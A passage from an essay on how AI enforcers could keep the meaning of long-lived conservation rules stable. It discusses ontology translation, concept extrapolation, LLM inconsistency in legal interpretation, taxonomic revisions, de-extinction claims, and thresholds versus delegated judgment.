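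His worked example is much simpler:

1. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places in a row. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal gives the right end a value of 1 and every other place a value of 0.
2. The agent discovers that the corridor has five places. Its goal assigns no value to any place in the new model.
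3. It looks for a translation that matches each new place to the old ones, using probabilities where the match is uncertain. In a good translation, the agent can use either model to predict what it would see and where it would end up under the other.
4. A computer search finds that the two ends match the old ends, the second place matches the old second, and the fourth matches the old third. The middle place matches the old second and third about equally well.
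5. The agent values each new place at the average of the matching old values, weighted by those probabilities. The right end gets 1 and the rest get 0.

Most people would agree with that result. But suppose the goal had been to stand in the third of the four places. Under the same translation, the fourth of the five places now scores 1 and the middle one about 0.5, so the agent goes to the fourth. This is right if its designers wanted it one step from the right end, and wrong if they wanted it two steps from the left end. In the old corridor these were the same place, so the designers had no reason to say which they meant. The translation uses only the structure of the two models, not the designers' reasons for choosing the goal.

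de Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and he hoped that others would improve on it. A model of a forest would be vastly larger than a corridor, but drafters face the same difficulty. In 2030 "the fir forest" and "the north slope between 1,200 and 1,700 metres" are the same place.

### Concepts as bundles of features

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes a more common version of the problem, in which the world changes rather than the agent's theory. Its example is death. People once defined death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart always came with permanent unconsciousness and a decaying brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and restart it. A police AI using the old definition would arrest heart surgeons for causing deaths, even though their patients might recover.

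On this account, nearly all human concepts are bundles of features that usually occur together. Model splintering happens when those features stop occurring together and the old label no longer clearly applies. Concept extrapolation means extending the concept to the new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. Doctors, for example, mostly moved to a brain-based definition of death, which they may have to change again if anyone learns to repair brains.

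In 2030, "fir forest" also referred to several things found together, including fir trees, cool air, damp ground, old trunks with owls in them and a particular piece of land. By 2130, the firs are uphill, the old trunks have rotted and oaks cover the land. Doctors could agree on a new definition of death because most people cared about the same part of the old one, whether the person could ever come back. A hydrologist, a birdwatcher and a villager may each have cared about a different part of the forest, so extrapolating the definition requires a record of which features mattered and how much.

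An AI can also learn the wrong feature from the start. Franklin and colleagues cite software that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs in medical images but was detecting the chest drains that doctors insert to treat them. Similarly, an AI trained to identify fir forest from winter satellite images might learn to detect only dark green areas, and it would then approve a spruce plantation.

Franklin and colleagues consider continual retraining essential, whereas Finnveden and colleagues want to go back to untouched copies because retraining might change an AI's values. An institution could use both approaches by having a stored copy review the decisions of a working system that keeps learning. It would then need a rule for cases where the two disagree.

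Franklin and colleagues say that only concepts people can state mathematically are exempt from splintering. Map coordinates are nearly exempt, but they still depend on a frame of reference. Australia drifts about 7 cm a year, and its surveyors have already had to move the national grid by 1.8 metres. Over three centuries it would drift about 21 metres, which matters little to a forest reserve but could matter to the owner of a hotel built against its boundary.

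### How steadily current models interpret words

Judges have begun to ask AI models what words mean. In 2024 the American appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) criticises proposals to rely on models in this way, because models don't always give the same answer twice, and a consistent answer may still be a poor measure of how people use a word.

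In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) repeatedly asked three models the same 500 legal questions to test their consistency. The models changed their answers on 10.6%, 43.0% and 50.4% of the questions. All three models were unstable on only 24 questions, so most of the instability came from the individual models rather than the questions.

Finnveden and colleagues would deal with random variation by having many systems judge a case separately and following the majority. This makes the answer more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. If 101 copies of a system judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time.

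The wording of a question also affects a model's verdict. *Prompting from the bench* tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes, using nine phrasings that should all have led to the same verdict. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same verdict every time. Three models each gave a single answer to all 138 disputes when the question was a plain yes or no. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, was fully consistent on five disputes and changed its verdict for only one phrasing on another 63. Some of the phrasings would confuse people too, such as asking whether one disagrees that somebody is not covered.

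Most of those models were small or old. *Prompting from the bench* reports a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues in which GPT-5, using its reasoning mode, was fairly robust to rephrasing but still matched people's answers poorly. Today's stronger models may be even more robust, which would largely solve the problem of sensitivity to rephrasing but not the poor match with people's answers.

Kruse (2026) reached a more favourable result with a different method. He had GPT-4o imitate the 2,835 people who took part in a 2020 survey about what counts as a "vehicle". The difference between the simulated and real answers was not statistically significant. This is encouraging, though it covers only one word, and the survey was published before the model was trained. If the method holds up for other words, an agency could store a simulated public in 2030 and survey it in 2230 about what counts as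 a "forest".

None of these tests used ecological terms, but drafters could run their own before they adopted a rule. He and colleagues offer a suitable measure of disagreement, the entropy of the verdicts:

*H* = −(the sum, over all verdicts, of *p* × log₂ *p*)

Here *p* is the share of interpreters who reach a given verdict. With five models, *H* is 0 if they all agree, 0.72 if they split four to one and 0.97 if they split three to two. He and colleagues propose rewriting a rule until *H* is low even in difficult cases, with a penalty for rewrites that differ too much from the original. The penalty is important because interpreters would agree perfectly on a rule that protected nothing.

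### One endangered fish becomes three, and another disappears

Biologists often revise species names, even though these look like the most stable words in a nature rule. The Pecos gambusia, a small fish that lives in desert springs in Texas and New Mexico, is on the US endangered list as *Gambusia nobilis*. Portnoy, Bretzing-Tungate and colleagues (2025), in *A total evidence approach justifies taxonomic splitting of the endangered Pecos gambusia*, compared the genes of 212 of these fish and concluded that they belong to three species. The old name now covers only the fish of Leon Creek in Texas. An AI that protected whatever biologists call *Gambusia nobilis* would drop the other two species from its list, even though the fish had not changed.

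One of the measures that Portnoy and colleagues used is an index of genetic divergence, on which values below 0.2 suggest a single species and values above 0.7 suggest separate ones. The three groups scored about 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. No number settled the question, so the researchers also considered family trees, the males' colours and the number of rays in the tail fin. They warn that an unrecognised species may go without protection, while wrongly splitting one species may stop managers from mixing small, inbred populations that need each other's genes.

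Research can also find that a protected species is part of another species, as it did with the snail darter, a Tennessee fish. The US government listed the fish as endangered in 1975 because the Tellico Dam threatened its only known home, according to the Department of the Interior, and has since declared it recovered. *Data from: Comparative species delimitation of a biological conservation icon* (2025), the archive of a genetic study, reports that the fish is a population of the stargazing darter, a species described in 1886.

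The merger might have made no legal difference. Legal Planet's *What is a species?* (2025) explains that the Endangered Species Act also covers subspecies and distinct population segments, so the fish could have qualified under another heading. But the Act covers population segments only for vertebrates, so a beetle in the same position would have had one fewer way to qualify. The researchers decided whether the two darters were separate species by comparing them with other pairs of closely related darters. Legal Planet points out that this may not be the standard society wants for deciding what to protect. The Center for Biological Diversity (2025), a campaign group, noted that the study had drawn attention from politicians who wanted to weaken the Act.

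De Blanc's translation procedure handles the split easily but not the merger. Each of the three new gambusias matches the one old species, so all three inherit its protection. But "stargazing darter" in the new classification matches two old species, one protected and one not, much as the middle of the corridor matched two old places. An AI could resolve the ambiguity if it had kept records of the fish in each river, not just the species names.

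Some taxonomic revisions reverse earlier ones. Genetic studies had divided one fanged frog from Borneo into as many as 18 species before a larger analysis supported only six or seven, according to Nautilus' *Fanged Frog of Borneo Shows Speciation Is Messy*. Over three centuries, taxonomists could split and merge a listed species several times. A drafter can avoid much of this problem by tying each name to preserved specimens, stored DNA and a map of the populations it covers, and by stating that a change of name alone neither adds nor removes protection.

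### The wolves announced as dire wolves

In April 2025 the American company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, a large predator that died out more than 10,000 years ago. Its scientists had made 20 edits to the DNA of grey wolf cells, chiefly to change traits such as size and coat, and surrogate dogs had given birth to three pups. Colossal said the two species share about 99.5% of their DNA, which leaves roughly 12 million differences in a genome of about 2.4 billion letters.

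The company's chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, defended calling the pups dire wolves by arguing that biologists can classify animals by how they look. The IUCN's specialists on wild dogs and wolves replied that the pups were neither dire wolves nor an adequate substitute for them. Shapiro herself told New Scientist in May that they were grey wolves with 20 genetic edits. The specialists are clearly right if species are defined by ancestry, and the claim is hard to check even by appearance because nobody has seen a living dire wolf.

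The table compares how the seven definitions would handle all three cases if an enforcing AI applied them literally.

| Definition | Gambusia split into three species | Snail darter merged with another species | Release of the edited wolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | No change in protected springs | No change in protected rivers | Covers them only inside the reserve |
| Species list | Two groups lose protection if the AI follows the name | The listed species no longer exists | Depends on whether the list goes by ancestry or looks |
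| Baseline | Same fish as in the old survey | Same fish as in the old survey | Alien under a 2030 survey, arguable under an ice-age baseline |
| Collapse | No change unless the fish help to define the ecosystem type | The same | Matters only if they alter how the ecosystem works |
| Physical setting | Protects the spring water in any case | Could stop the dam for changing the river | No objection |
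| Process | Could stop people draining the springs | Could stop the dam as interference | Forbidden as interference |
| Delegated judgment | Asks which fish the drafters meant to save | Asks whether the population was worth saving | Asks what the release is for |

The word "extinct" may split into several meanings, as "dead" did, and that is a greater risk to a nature rule than Colossal's three pups in a fenced enclosure. Until recently, the death of a species' last member also meant the permanent loss of its genes and its way of life. In 2020 scientists cloned a black-footed ferret from cells frozen in 1988 and recovered genes that living ferrets had lost. The clone was a real black-footed ferret, unlike a living relative edited to resemble an extinct animal. If a rule doesn't distinguish between the two, a company could offer to replace the mountain's last owls with similar owls from a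 laboratory and argue that the listed species was safe. That argument already has political appeal. Doug Burgum, the US interior secretary, welcomed Colossal's announcement and praised innovation over regulation.

### Original meaning, purpose and the case for judgment

American lawyers have long disagreed about how to apply old words to new cases. Those who favour original meaning ask how ordinary readers understood the words when the law was passed. They argue that judges would otherwise replace the law with their own preferences, and that only legislators should update it. Those who favour purpose ask what the law was meant to achieve, because legislators can't foresee every case.

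In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), a case about a dam that threatened the snail darter, the Supreme Court majority held that the Endangered Species Act had no exception for a nearly finished dam, and that Congress had meant to stop extinctions whatever the cost. Justice Lewis Powell dissented because he thought Congress couldn't have intended such an absurd result. Congress then ordered the dam's completion. Legal Planet cites an economic analysis which found that abandoning the dam would have been the better choice, even after tens of millions of dollars had been spent on it. An AI allowed to set aside absurd results might have approved the dam for a reason that turned out to be wrong.

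A stored mind from 2030 would be excellent at interpreting "forest" by its original meaning, since it would know how people used the word that year. It could also apply the definition's purpose if the drafters had explained it. The main attraction of delegated judgment is that an interpreter who knows the purpose can handle cases that no clause covers. For example, one who knows that the drafters cared most about the owl can protect young firs above the boundary, keep old oaks with suitable hollows and ignore a change in the owl's Latin name.

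Whether a definition keeps its meaning depends greatly on how the AI judges cases. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model's rulings depended strongly on precedent and not on how sympathetic the defendant seemed, whereas sympathy had influenced the judges. This is in slight tension with the finding by Nunes and colleagues that models weigh a rule's purpose, though a model can consider purpose without being swayed by sympathy. An AI enforcer that closely followed precedent would be predictable, but it could keep applying rulings from 2050 to a mountain that no longer resembled the one in those cases.

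The main weakness of judgment is that outsiders can't easily check it. If the AI allows a hotel because the drafters "would have accepted it", no measurement can prove the decision wrong. Applicants could also present their case in different ways until one succeeds, which *Prompting from the bench* calls "prompt shopping". Public officials face similar pressure, but an applicant with a copy of the model could test thousands of versions in private.

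Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution can suspect drift if a ruling plainly contradicts the stated values, if an untouched copy of the original system rejects a fair summary of the newer system's reasoning, or if the ruling depends on the order of the arguments. The third test is easy to run and hard to object to, but the second could block real learning. Suppose the officials who banned burning in Jasper had stored a mind that shared their views. Decades later, when park staff wanted to bring back small fires, that mind might have rejected the plan as a betrayal of the park. To judge the plan fairly, it would have had to learn a good deal of fire ecology, and then it would no longer have been an untouched copy.

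### The case for thresholds

Anyone can check a written threshold. If a rule requires one hollow-bearing tree per hectare, a ranger, a journalist and the logging company can all count them and should get roughly the same number. The AI doesn't have to understand why hollows matter, so its values have less opportunity to drift. Companies also know in advance what they may do.

But a threshold reflects only what its drafters knew. If possums start to need larger hollows, or use rock crevices instead, the number stays the same. People may also try to meet the number rather than protect the habitat. Franklin and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. A company could meet the requirement by drilling holes in a thousand young trees, then fell all the old ones. A judge would probably recognize the evasion,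 but an AI that only counted hollows would approve the felling.

*Adding Biosphere Protection to AI* (Rogers, 2026) describes a small project that is already trying to build fixed limits into an AI. Its Biosphere Sentinel, an adviser on ecological decisions that runs on four computers in Arizona, was still in its first phase of testing in April 2026. The adviser's mandatory limits come from the planetary boundaries, nine estimates of how much people can alter things like the climate and fresh water before the risks to the Earth as a whole become serious. Scientists have revised the boundaries more than once since proposing them in 2009, so the adviser's limits will need updating too. Rogers reports that people have already crossed seven of the nine. The adviser can fairly conclude from this that the world needs less damage overall, but it would need rules that are much more local to decide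 whether a hotel may be built above a particular fir forest.
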